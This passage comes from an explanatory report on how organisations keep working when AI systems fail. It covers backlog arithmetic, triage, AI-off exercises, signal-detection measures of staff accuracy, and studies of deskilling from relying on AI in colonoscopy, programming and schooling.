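The fifth, Extruded Solutions, makes aluminium parts for carmakers, builders and others. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that it was running at 50% of capacity two days after the attack. By 26 March, most of the business area had reached 70–80%, but its Building Systems unit was almost at a standstill, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019). On 28 March, Hydro put output at 80–85% in most of the area and 40–50% in Building Systems.

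The first of these figures best shows what people achieved by hand, because the later ones also reflect Hydro's progress in restoring its computers. Hydro's smelters and presses still did the physical work, so people had to do only the work of the computers that helped run them, whereas the UK flight-plan software had done nearly the whole task. Extruded Solutions makes many different parts for many customers, so it probably relied more than the smelters did on computers to know what to make next.

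The share of work that people can take over depends heavily on how much of the task the AI did. If an assessor already reads each claim and the AI only suggests a payment, losing the AI might slow the assessor by a fifth. An assessor who only approves the AI's decisions would have to do the whole job.

In these cases, manual output ranged from nothing to almost the normal level, so the insurer can't use a general ratio to check its own figure of 30%.

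### How a backlog grows and clears

Work that people can't do during an outage usually has to be done later. Four numbers give a first estimate of how much will pile up and how long it will last:

- *a* is the number of new cases that arrive each day
- *m* is the number people can handle each day by hand
- *c* is the number the organisation can handle each day once its AI is back
- *T* is the length of the outage in days

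During the outage, the queue grows by *a* − *m* cases a day, so the backlog at the end is (*a* − *m*)*T*. New cases keep arriving afterwards, so only the spare capacity, *c* − *a*, can go to the backlog. Clearing it takes (*a* − *m*)*T* / (*c* − *a*) days.

For the insurer, *a* is 1,000 and *m* is 300, so a five-day outage leaves a backlog of 3,500 claims. If the insurer can handle 1,200 claims a day with its AI working, it has spare capacity for 200 a day and needs 17.5 working days, or three and a half weeks, to clear the backlog. The table below shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

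| Case | Backlog | Working days to clear |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day outage, as above | 3,500 | 17.5 |
| Nobody can work by hand (*m* = 0) | 5,000 | 25 |
| Staff can assess 440 a day (*m* = 440) | 2,800 | 14 |
| Outage lasts a day less (*T* = 4) | 2,800 | 14 |
| Less spare capacity afterwards (*c* = 1,050) | 3,500 | 70 |
| Ten-day switch-off (*T* = 10) | 7,000 | 35 |

Restoring the AI one day sooner reduces the backlog as much as raising manual capacity by nearly half, and it may be much cheaper. In the UK flight-plan failure, NATS's engineers took more than four hours to contact the software's manufacturer, which estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. Contacting the manufacturer earlier would probably have helped more passengers than adding a few typists.

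Spare capacity after the outage matters just as much. UK controllers were back to normal by the evening, but the backlog of passengers lasted for the rest of the week. It was a busy holiday period, and airlines could put stranded passengers only in unsold seats. An AI system may be able to clear a backlog faster. If the insurer's provider let it process 5,000 claims a day for a short time, the 3,500 old claims would take less than a day to clear. But if a person has to approve each decision, *c* is the number that people can approve.

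A backlog can take much longer to clear than any one claim has to wait. After the ten-day switch-off, the insurer needs 35 working days to get back to normal. But if it handles each day's urgent claims first and then the oldest routine ones, no routine claim waits more than about ten working days, well within the insurer's limit of 20.

The formula assumes that *a* and *m* stay constant, but in real disruptions they often don't. Airlines tend to change their flight plans when there are delays, which gives staff more to type in when they can least manage it. Attacked hospitals instead had less work, because neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients they lost. Neighbouring hospitals can do this only while their own systems are running.

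The insurer should expect worried customers to phone about their claims. If the calls take up a tenth of the assessors' time, *m* falls from 300 to 270 and the five-day backlog rises to 3,650. If it takes half a day to call in the staff and give them access to the files, they assess 150 fewer claims, which adds about as much to the backlog as the calls do. A recorded message that tells callers when to expect a decision might save more time than another assessor would.

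### Urgent work first

The backlog formula treats all claims alike. The table below shows the effect of having staff take urgent claims first during the five-day outage. In both columns, 1,250 urgent claims arrive over the week, spread evenly among the routine ones.

| | In order of arrival | Urgent claims first |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided in the week | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Urgent claims decided the same day | 75 | 1,250 |
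| Urgent claims still waiting on Friday evening | 875 | 0 |
| Total backlog | 3,500 | 3,500 |

If staff take claims in order of arrival, they decide 300 on Monday, of which 75 are urgent. On Tuesday they start with Monday's leftovers, and by Friday evening they are only halfway through Tuesday's claims, so people whose houses burned down on Wednesday have still heard nothing. If staff take urgent claims first, the backlog is the same size but contains only claims that can wait.

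Triage is no longer enough when urgent cases arrive faster than staff can handle them, and the backlog formula then applies to the urgent cases alone. If a storm raised urgent claims to 400 a day while staff could still assess only 300, then 100 families a day would miss the same-day limit, and 500 would be waiting after five days. A small workforce can therefore cover an outage in an ordinary week but not one during a disaster. The insurer should plan for outages using the number of urgent claims on a bad day rather than an average one.

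Triage can also mean stopping new work to protect work already under way. NATS's staff gave priority to updating the data for aircraft in the air, because these had to land, and held back aircraft that hadn't taken off. They also exempted some priority flights from the limits. Holding flights back left passengers stuck in departure lounges, but NATS recorded no safety incidents as a result of the failure.

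Hospitals under attack had less freedom to put urgent cases first. McGlave and colleagues found that only unplanned admissions fell. An emergency patient may need a scan at once, and if the hospital can't provide one, it makes sense to send the ambulance elsewhere. Triage should therefore take account of what staff can still do safely, as well as how much each patient needs help.

Staff also have to reorder the queue as cases get worse. A leaking roof may be routine on Monday and urgent by Thursday, when the ceiling has come down. The insurer's staff have time for 50 routine claims a day, and they could use some of that time to read messages from waiting customers and move up those whose cases have got worse. Without this check, the insurer could decide every claim marked urgent on time and still leave people without a home because their claims were marked routine.

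### Work that no workforce ever did

In the late 1990s NATS handled flight plans mostly by hand, and software took over most of the job in 2004. NATS now considers it impractical for people to match peaks of more than 800 plans an hour. Some other tasks have no earlier manual service to return to, because AI can make a task so cheap that an organisation starts doing it on a scale that no workforce ever attempted.

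Before the insurer had AI, for example, its four fraud investigators spent half an hour on each suspicious claim and could check 64 a day between them. The AI now screens all 1,000 claims that come in each day. Doing the same by hand would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 investigators. The insurer never employed that many, so it can't bring back enough of them from other departments or from retirement.

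To return safely to checking 64 claims a day, the insurer would also have to bring back its old two-week delay in paying claims, which gave it time to notice something odd. It now often pays the same day because screening is instant. If it dropped the screening but kept paying at once, it would be more exposed to fraud than before it had any AI.

Families with nowhere to sleep can't wait two weeks, so the insurer needs a different arrangement for urgent claims. The investigators could check the 64 that look riskiest. The insurer could advance the other 186 claimants up to £500 each and check their claims fully once the AI was back. Even if all 186 claims were fraudulent, it would lose at most £93,000 a day.

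AI may also increase the number of cases that arrive. Suppose the insurer's customers used to send in 700 claims a day and now send 1,000, because an answer takes minutes and even a cracked phone screen seems worth claiming for. During an outage, the insurer could ask people with small claims to wait before filing. If 300 customers a day agreed, the five-day backlog would fall from 3,500 to 2,000. Many of them would file later, so this would mostly postpone the work, but it would keep the queue shorter while staff were busiest.

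Some of this extra work is important even though people once managed without it, and going without it can become dangerous if an outage lasts long enough. A hospital might use AI to look for early signs of cancer in every scan, where doctors had previously looked only in patients at high risk. If the AI failed for a week, doctors could go back to checking the high-risk patients and keep the other scans for later. If it failed for a year, some of the other patients would have cancers that nobody had found in time.

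Some work, such as handling card payments, is too fast for people to take over at any staffing level. Staff can still decide whether the bank should switch to fixed rules or another model, accept only small payments, or stop taking payments altogether, and they can help customers whose payments don't go through.

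## Testing what staff can do without AI

The insurer is still assuming that its staff can handle 300 claims a day by hand. To check this, it needs an AI-off exercise, a planned period in which staff run a real or simulated service without AI while somebody measures how well they do.

A 2026 proposal for chemical plants would require such exercises. A plant would have to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on errors. In the plants the proposal describes, AI suggests equipment settings and sorts alarms, while separate safety systems shut a unit down if the pressure or temperature gets too high. A plant could keep these safety systems and still lose the staff who know how to run it by hand.

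The proposal includes a hypothetical example of an exercise on a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. The AI starts to push the column too hard, and the operators switch the AI off. One junior operator then realises that they have only covered running the column without AI in training slides. Plants could copy this design, but the example provides no evidence of how well they would do.

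### Switching the AI off

An exercise should begin with the decision to stop the AI, because somebody has to make it in a real failure. Under the proposal, operators would switch the AI off, or let it only give advice, if its data were missing, its actions made the equipment swing back and forth, the unit came close to an emergency shutdown, or they thought something was wrong. The insurer's triggers could be an outage lasting until 10.20 a.m., more than five wrong decisions in a sample of 100, or an assessor seeing several strange payments in one morning.

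The proposal lets the operator at the controls stop the AI without waiting for a specialist team. The shift supervisor decides how long it stays off, and security staff investigate but can't veto an urgent safety decision. Hospitals have similar rules for losing access to their electronic patient records. A US government guide, ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), recommends a written policy on when to declare a failure, who is then in charge, and how everyone will hear about it, with a paper copy of the policy on each ward.

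If the organiser of the insurer's exercise announces at 9 a.m. that the AI is off, nobody learns whether an assessor would have dared to stop it. It would be better to give an assessor some suspicious AI decisions and see whether they stop the AI.

### Running the service

When the university hospital in Ulm, Germany, rehearsed a ransomware attack in May 2022, it couldn't shut down its network without putting patients at risk. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes how the normal shift carried on while a second shift worked alongside it, using paper forms and treating the equipment as disconnected. Radiology, the pharmacy, the chemistry laboratory and the computing centre took part, and the hospital's crisis managers practised at the same time.

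The insurer could copy a day's claims and give them to a team working without AI, while the AI decides the originals. No customer would wait any longer, and the insurer could compare the two sets of decisions. But this test would leave out some of the trouble a real failure causes, such as calls from worried customers. Once the team had done well in the test, the insurer could switch the AI off in one region for a day.

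During the Ulm exercise, mobile reception for the emergency phones was unreliable in parts of the hospital, and the video conference planned for the end never took place because too many phones couldn't connect to the internet. Pfenninger and colleagues estimated that departments' output would fall to between a quarter and a third of normal. They based this on preparatory reviews, a survey and written reports, not on a count of patients treated. The blood bank, which still worked mostly on paper, was among the best prepared.

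Pfenninger and colleagues acknowledge that preparing for the exercise was probably worth more than the exercise itself. Eight months earlier, only one of the 60 units they reviewed had a written plan for an IT failure, but by the end about 87% did. The insurer might therefore gain a good deal just by setting a date for an exercise.

### Tools, length and warning

A test should remove only the tools that staff would lose in the failure. In the chemical proposal, operators keep their control screens, emergency stops and written procedures, but lose the AI's suggested settings, alarm sorting and breakdown forecasts. The insurer's staff keep their ordinary systems but lose every AI tool used in claims, including the one that finds the right policy.

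Some replacements have to be ready beforehand. ONC recommends that hospitals keep a read-only copy of patient records, ideally updated at least every hour, and enough paper forms in each area to last eight hours. For the insurer, the equivalents might be stored policy summaries and a printed checklist for assessing a claim.

Eight hours' worth of forms would run out early in a serious cyberattack. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, tells them to prepare for life-critical technology to be offline for four weeks or longer, according to HealthITSecurity's *Joint Commission Releases Guidance on Preserving Patient Safety After Cyberattack*. The American Hospital Association (AHA 2023) quotes its cybersecurity director, John Riggi, calling for procedures that can sustain care for up to four weeks. The 72 hours in the chemical proposal would cover many outages, but not the insurer's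 ten-day switch-off.

Few organisations could rehearse for that long with all their staff. Ulm compressed 72 simulated hours into three real hours, which tests decisions but not stamina. The insurer could instead have the whole team work without AI for one day and a small group continue for ten. The one-day exercise would show how well the changeover worked and how many claims the team could handle, while the longer exercise would show whether people slowed down or made more mistakes as they tired.

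Whether to warn staff depends on what the organiser wants to learn. An unannounced drill shows whether people can find the forms and log in to the backup, and ONC recommends at least one a year. In Ulm, one or two people from each area helped plan the exercise and the rest came unprepared. Staff don't necessarily resent surprises. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* reports on drills at health centres in New York, where people posing as patients with infectious diseases arrived without notice, and about 95% of participants found the drills plausible. The insurer should probably announce its first exercise but not later ones, because a surprise at the start would mostly reveal missing passwords.

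### Reaching stable manual control, and going back

An exercise should also record how long staff take to get manual work under control. The chemical proposal suggests setting a target, such as stabilizing the unit within set limits in 30 minutes. In its imagined exercise, staff expect to need 15 to 30 minutes but find that it could take considerably longer, though nobody has measured this.

The insurer could call its service stable once staff had decided at least 32 urgent claims an hour for two hours, with no more errors than it allows. That rate is enough to finish 250 claims in an eight-hour day. The time needed for the changeover also reduces how long the insurer can wait for the AI to recover. The 80-minute wait given earlier assumed that staff would start at full speed. If they first need 50 minutes to find the files and log in, managers have only 30 minutes to decide whether to switch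 to staff.

Bringing the AI back needs rehearsal too. Under the proposal, engineers first find the cause of the failure and check the model and its data. The AI then only advises for a time, while people keep running the unit and compare its suggestions with their own decisions. The insurer could let its AI assess claims for two days without deciding any, then give it back the routine claims first and the urgent ones last. Staff would also have to enter into the system everything they had done by hand, as hospitals do with their paper records, or the AI might pay a claim that an assessor had already paid.

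### When the AI is running but wrong

An exercise that starts with an obvious outage leaves out failures that staff may not notice. In *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?*, written for the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, Rocky Scopelliti recommends rehearsing both the loss of AI and the harder case in which it is running, with full permission to act, but is wrong. In the proposed test, staff must notice the problem, cut the AI off from other systems, take back its permissions, carry on without it and work out what it did.

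The hardest part for staff may be noticing that a system has failed. In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021) put 20 intensive-care nurses in a simulated ward with actors as patients. The nurses believed the study was about improving workflows. The monitors began, one after another, to show dangerously low blood pressure, although the patients said they felt fine.

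No nurse rejected the readings until all six monitors sounded the alarm at once. By the end, 12 had rejected them but eight had not, and four of those eight gave treatment that would have harmed a real patient. The nurses who recognised the fault tended to talk more with patients and to rely more on simple instruments that weren't connected to the network. The study was small, and the insurer's assessors would probably have fewer clues, since they wouldn't have the customer in front of them. The insurer could mix wrong AI recommendations into a simulated queue and time how long somebody takes to stop the AI.

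### Measuring accuracy with planted errors

Speed is easy to measure, but an assessor can be fast by approving everything. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) propose a way to measure accuracy as well. They adapt signal detection theory, a standard method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of thing apart.

The insurer would choose an error that staff must catch, such as a repair invoice that includes damage the policy doesn't cover. It would then take claims that experts had already checked, plant this error in some of them and leave the others clean. Assessors who hadn't seen the claims would work through them without AI and flag any that looked wrong. US regulators similarly use simulated emergencies to test nuclear reactor operators.

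The test gives two results. The hit rate is the share of planted errors that the assessors flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean claims that they flag by mistake. The insurer needs both, because an assessor who flagged every claim would have a hit rate of 100%. A single number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose each claim makes an assessor suspicious to some degree, and the assessor flags every claim above a certain level. The levels of suspicion for clean claims form a bell curve, with most near the middle and few at the extremes. The levels for claims with errors form a bell curve of the same shape, but further towards the suspicious end. d′ is the distance between the middles of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. If d′ is zero, the assessor can't tell claims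 with errors from clean ones.

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0. 5% lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations left of the middle, so z(5%) is −1.645. Similarly, z(90%) is 1.282.

Suppose the insurer's assessors get the results in Gan and Gan's main example, which are illustrative rather than measured. They catch 50% of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the clean claims, so their d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To catch 90% of the errors with the same false alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 2.926 (1.282 + 1.645, apart from rounding).

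### Catching more errors by flagging more claims

Assessors can catch more errors without becoming more skilled if they flag claims more readily. In Gan and Gan's example, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifts the hit rate from 50% to 78.9%. Flagging more claims also creates extra work. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 250 urgent claims each day contain an error, and a second assessor has to check every flagged claim, which takes as long as the first assessment.

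| d′ | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Errors caught, of 20 | Clean claims flagged, of 230 | Assessments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 50% | 10 | 12 | 272 |
| 1.645 | 10% | 64% | 13 | 23 | 286 |
| 1.645 | 20% | 79% | 16 | 46 | 312 |
| 2.926 | 5% | 90% | 18 | 12 | 280 |

Staff can make only 300 assessments a day, so at a false-alarm rate of 20% they would miss the same-day limit for some families. At 10% the insurer would stay within the limit and catch three more errors a day than at 5%. Better-trained staff would catch 18 errors and need fewer second checks.

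The formula may exaggerate what assessors gain from being more suspicious. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked airport security officers to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 officers who became more suspicious as a result, the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Their hit rate for weapons and other banned items they hadn't seen in training rose from 58% to 71%, less than the 81% or so expected if d′ had stayed constant. Their average time to clear a harmless bag rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds.

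One possible reason is that banned items vary in difficulty, so their bell curve is wider than the one for harmless bags. If the insurer's assessors followed the same pattern, a 20% false-alarm rate would give a hit rate of about 69% instead of 79%. Gan and Gan recommend checking for this difference in width and using a modified version of d′ if necessary. The insurer could also run the test twice, once with the usual instructions and once telling assessors to flag anything doubtful, and time both.

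### Separating the AI's contribution from the person's

The insurer can estimate how much the AI adds by testing the same people with and without it. In Gan and Gan's example, people with the AI catch 91.1% of errors, again with 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2.993, compared with 1.645 without the AI. When two sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up, so the insurer subtracts the squares rather than the d′ values themselves. The square of 2.993 is 8.96 and the square of 1.645 is 2.71, so the AI contributes 6.25, more than twice as much as the people.

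In the example, people with no training in the task would score 0.25, so trained skill accounts for 2.46 of the staff's 2.71. Catching 90% of errors without AI would require a score of 8.56, of which trained skill would have to supply 8.31, about 3.4 times what the staff have. An insurer that catches half its errors by hand may therefore be much further from catching 90% than it sounds.

The insurer can also score the AI alone on the same claims. If the AI scores 6.25, assessors using it should reach 8.96 and catch about 91% of errors. If they catch only 85%, they may be deferring to the AI when they should trust their own judgement, or they and the AI may be relying on the same clues. The comparison works best when the AI reports how suspicious a claim is, because a pass or fail omits the degree of suspicion.

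Retesting the AI on new claims could also reveal a silent failure. If its d′ falls while its answers keep arriving on time, the insurer knows something is wrong before customers complain.

### How many claims the test needs

A small test can't measure skill very precisely. With 100 claims containing errors and 100 clean ones, the standard error of d′ in Gan and Gan's example is about 0.25. If the measured d′ is 1.645, the true value probably lies between about 1.15 and 2.14, which at a 5% false-alarm rate means catching between 31% and 69% of errors. A test of this size can distinguish staff who catch half the errors from staff who catch 90%, but it can't detect a slight decline since the last test.

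Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean claims. A 5% false-alarm rate means only five false alarms in 100, and three more would lower d′ from 1.645 to about 1.4. With 400 clean claims instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16. The whole test would then take 500 claims, or less than two days' work for a team that handles 300 a day. This scores the team as a whole. To score each assessor as precisely, the insurer would have to give each one 500 claims.

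d′ doesn't measure speed, so the insurer also has to record how many claims staff finish in a day. An assessor who catches 90% of errors but takes all morning over each claim would be little use in an outage.

### How a test can mislead

A fallback test can overstate what staff can do, even if nobody cheats. In July 2024, 60 staff at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea rehearsed a computer failure in a virtual copy of the hospital. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staff completed every simulated patient's visit with no billing errors. But there were only seven patients, while the real hospital typically has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day. Department heads had picked the participants, who had all received instruction in the emergency software beforehand, and the network stayed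 on. The exercise is useful as a proof of concept for the training platform, which is how Bae and colleagues present it, but it doesn't show that the hospital could get through a normal day.

The choice of participants can greatly distort the result. Suppose the insurer has 30 assessors. The ten fastest can each handle 15 claims a day by hand, and the other 20 can each handle seven or eight, for a total of about 300. If managers test only the fastest ten and multiply the result by three, they will estimate the total at 450. The insurer should choose participants at random from the people who would be on duty in a real failure, including new staff who have never worked without AI.

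Testing people on familiar cases also overstates their ability. In the airport study, officers caught 79% of banned items they knew from training but only 58% of new ones. An insurer that used the same practice claims every year would partly be testing memory. As Gan and Gan point out, an AI may fail because the work has changed, in which case the people who take over would face unfamiliar cases. An insurer that expects to switch off its AI after a new kind of fraud appears should test staff on kinds of fraud they haven't seen before.

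A short test at a quiet time puts little strain on staff. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that took its main computer system offline at 2 a.m. for about 90 minutes of planned maintenance. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, but staff issued only 22 prescriptions on the backup system in that time. Choosing a quiet time was a sensible way to protect patients, but it meant the downtime couldn't show what would happen on a Monday morning. The insurer should hold at least one exercise on a busy day and let it run long enough for a queue to build up.

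Some AI may also stay on without anybody realising. The insurer might switch off its claims system but forget the AI in its document search or email, or an assessor might paste a difficult claim into a chatbot on a phone. The organiser can use a register of AI tools to block them on the network, then check the records afterwards. The experts who set the correct answers for the test claims should work without the AI too, because if they rely on it, staff who repeat its mistakes will be marked correct.

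Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. Many airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and officers who miss too many may have to retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers at a European airport rate 600 of these images. In 34% they found visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, but officers who learn to spot the fakes could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

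The insurer could avoid some of this by testing staff on mistakes that audits and complaints have uncovered. But the test would still leave out any kind of error that nobody has ever noticed, and staff may be worst at catching those.

The number of planted errors also matters, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found it more often when the researchers added displays containing the letter and told them the answer after each one. Later experiments suggested that the added targets helped by making the letter seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find similar targets.

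If half the claims in a test contain errors, assessors may be more alert than they would be in a real outage, when only 8% of urgent claims contain them. The insurer could plant errors at the real rate instead, but it would then need 1,250 claims to include 100 errors, which would take the whole team more than four days to assess.

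## How much skill is lost while AI does the work

An AI-off exercise shows what staff can do on the day of the test, but the AI may not fail until a year later. During that year, the insurer's assessors may have processed hardly any claims by hand. Some experienced staff may have left, and their replacements may never have worked without AI. The tester therefore has to estimate how much of the measured fallback capacity will remain when the AI fails.

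### Four ways to do badly without AI

When their AI stops, people may struggle for reasons other than lost skill. They may never have learned the skill, they may be too used to trusting the AI, or they may not know what the AI was doing when it stopped. The table shows what each of these would look like at the insurer.

| Weakness | Example | Effect on the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | An assessor who used to settle 15 claims a day by hand now manages ten | The last test overstates the reserve, and by more each month |
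| Never acquiring it | An assessor hired last year has only ever approved the AI's decisions | The staff list overstates the reserve |
| Deferring to the machine | An assessor thinks a payment looks odd but approves it because the AI did | If the AI is wrong but still running, the fallback starts late or not at all |
| Not following the current situation | A skilled assessor doesn't know which claims the AI has half finished | The first hours are slow, and then work speeds up |

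A firm that confuses them may pay for the wrong remedy. A short refresher course can't replace the two years of practice that a new assessor never had, and staff can't learn from any course what the AI promised a customer yesterday.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

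Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points, with a margin of error from about two to ten points.

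The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. But the doctors' workload had also grown. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free time to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The doctors may therefore have spent less time on each inspection, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on this.

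With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues think that the doctors' own performance had dropped, and that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it has already weakened. But the figure could also be lower because the later patients had fewer adenomas or because the examinations were more rushed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

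In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it would need without AI. A fallback plan depends on those skills, so this interpretation offers planners little reassurance. Replying to this letter and other critics, the Polish team said its study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to reach definite conclusions.

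### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. These polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they don't need a laboratory test.

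The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it, and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate without AI had changed significantly.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If the Polish doctors had merely got used to waiting for the AI's markers, the habit might disappear once the AI was gone for good. The Polish figure might then be the better guide to the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian figure to a long outage.

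Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians did not rely on AI enough to lose skill. It did not help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues think they may have been reluctant to use it. The study was also too small to rule out a substantial loss, since the true rate for the experienced doctors after AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 31%.

Doctors at a Japanese hospital worked both with and without AI during the same period, as in Poland, but they got no worse. The hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, as Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without, matched so that the patients were similar. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas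 before the AI arrived kept improving even in the rooms without it, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team says that the good doctors may have learned from the AI. Three years of ordinary experience might also have improved them.

The timing of the tests therefore can't fully explain why only the Polish doctors got worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The review's only direct evidence of lost unaided skill comes from the Polish doctors. The nine studies it appraises don't include the Norwegian or Japanese ones, which would have made the case for deskilling look even weaker.

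### Skills that nobody uses

Office software can take over a whole task, so staff may stop practising it entirely, whereas a doctor using AI still guides the camera and watches the screen. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) described a firm that removed its accounting software and found that its staff no longer had the skill to do the work. Frimpong (2026) cites them in *AI Debris* to argue that removing a system doesn't restore the human ability it displaced. The organisation may have too few skilled people and no written record of what former staff knew, and the remaining staff may doubt their own judgement.

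This case involved only one firm, which lost accounting software rather than AI. But it is closer to the insurer's situation than colonoscopy is, because the insurer's assessors might also go years without settling a claim from start to finish.

How fast unused skills fade depends partly on the task. Gan and Gan cite research by Arthur and colleagues (1998), who found that people lose mental skills and skills that depend on accuracy faster than physical ones. Assessing a claim is mental work that depends on accuracy, so the insurer should expect a relatively fast decline. But that research is about skills people have stopped using, and an assessor who carefully checks the AI's decisions still uses part of the skill, though one who approves them at a glance probably doesn't.

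### Staff who never learned the work

Even if nobody forgot anything, the reserve could shrink as people retired. Suppose the insurer has 30 assessors who can each settle ten claims a day by hand, for a total of 300. Three retire each year, and their replacements learn only to approve the AI's decisions. After one year the team can settle 270 claims a day by hand, and after two years 240, which is too few for the 250 urgent claims.

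The old way of training assessors may have disappeared without anyone deciding to end it. New assessors used to start with simple claims, such as cracked phones and burst pipes, and moved on to house fires after a few hundred of these. The simple claims are also the easiest to hand to AI, and if the insurer does so, new assessors can no longer practise on them.

There is good experimental evidence that people can finish a task with AI without learning how to do it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on understanding the library, reading code that used it, and finding errors.

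Anthropic reports that in Shen and Tamkin's research there, the programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, while those who hadn't scored 67%. The AI users were not significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to solve them alone.

This experiment shows a failure to learn, not a loss of skill, since nobody knew the library beforehand. It also shows that the problem isn't limited to beginners, because more than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasted.

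The result varied greatly with how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six patterns.

| How the programmer used the AI | Time taken (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
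| Left all the code to the AI | 19.5 | 39% |
| Left more and more of the code to the AI | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 31 | 24% |

AI users who tried to understand the code did about as well as people without AI, or better. But the 26 people with AI were spread over six patterns of use, so each pattern's score comes from only a few people. They also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or able programmers to begin with.

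Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in high school mathematics. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but after the researchers took it away, they scored lower than classmates who had never used it. It is more likely that these students never learned the mathematics than that they lost a skill they once had, because the AI did the exercises that taught it to their classmates. People still sometimes cite the result as a case of deskilling.

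In both experiments, performance with AI was a poor guide to what people could do without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes the same point about competitive programming, where two people can produce the same work with AI even if one uses it to replace practice and the other to get more out of practice. Yao followed 10,419 users of a website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban it. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds letting in people who had acquired the skill and keeping out those who had let AI do their practice. An insurer that promotes assessors on the quality of their AI-assisted work doesn't screen for what they can do without AI.

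### When AI helps people learn

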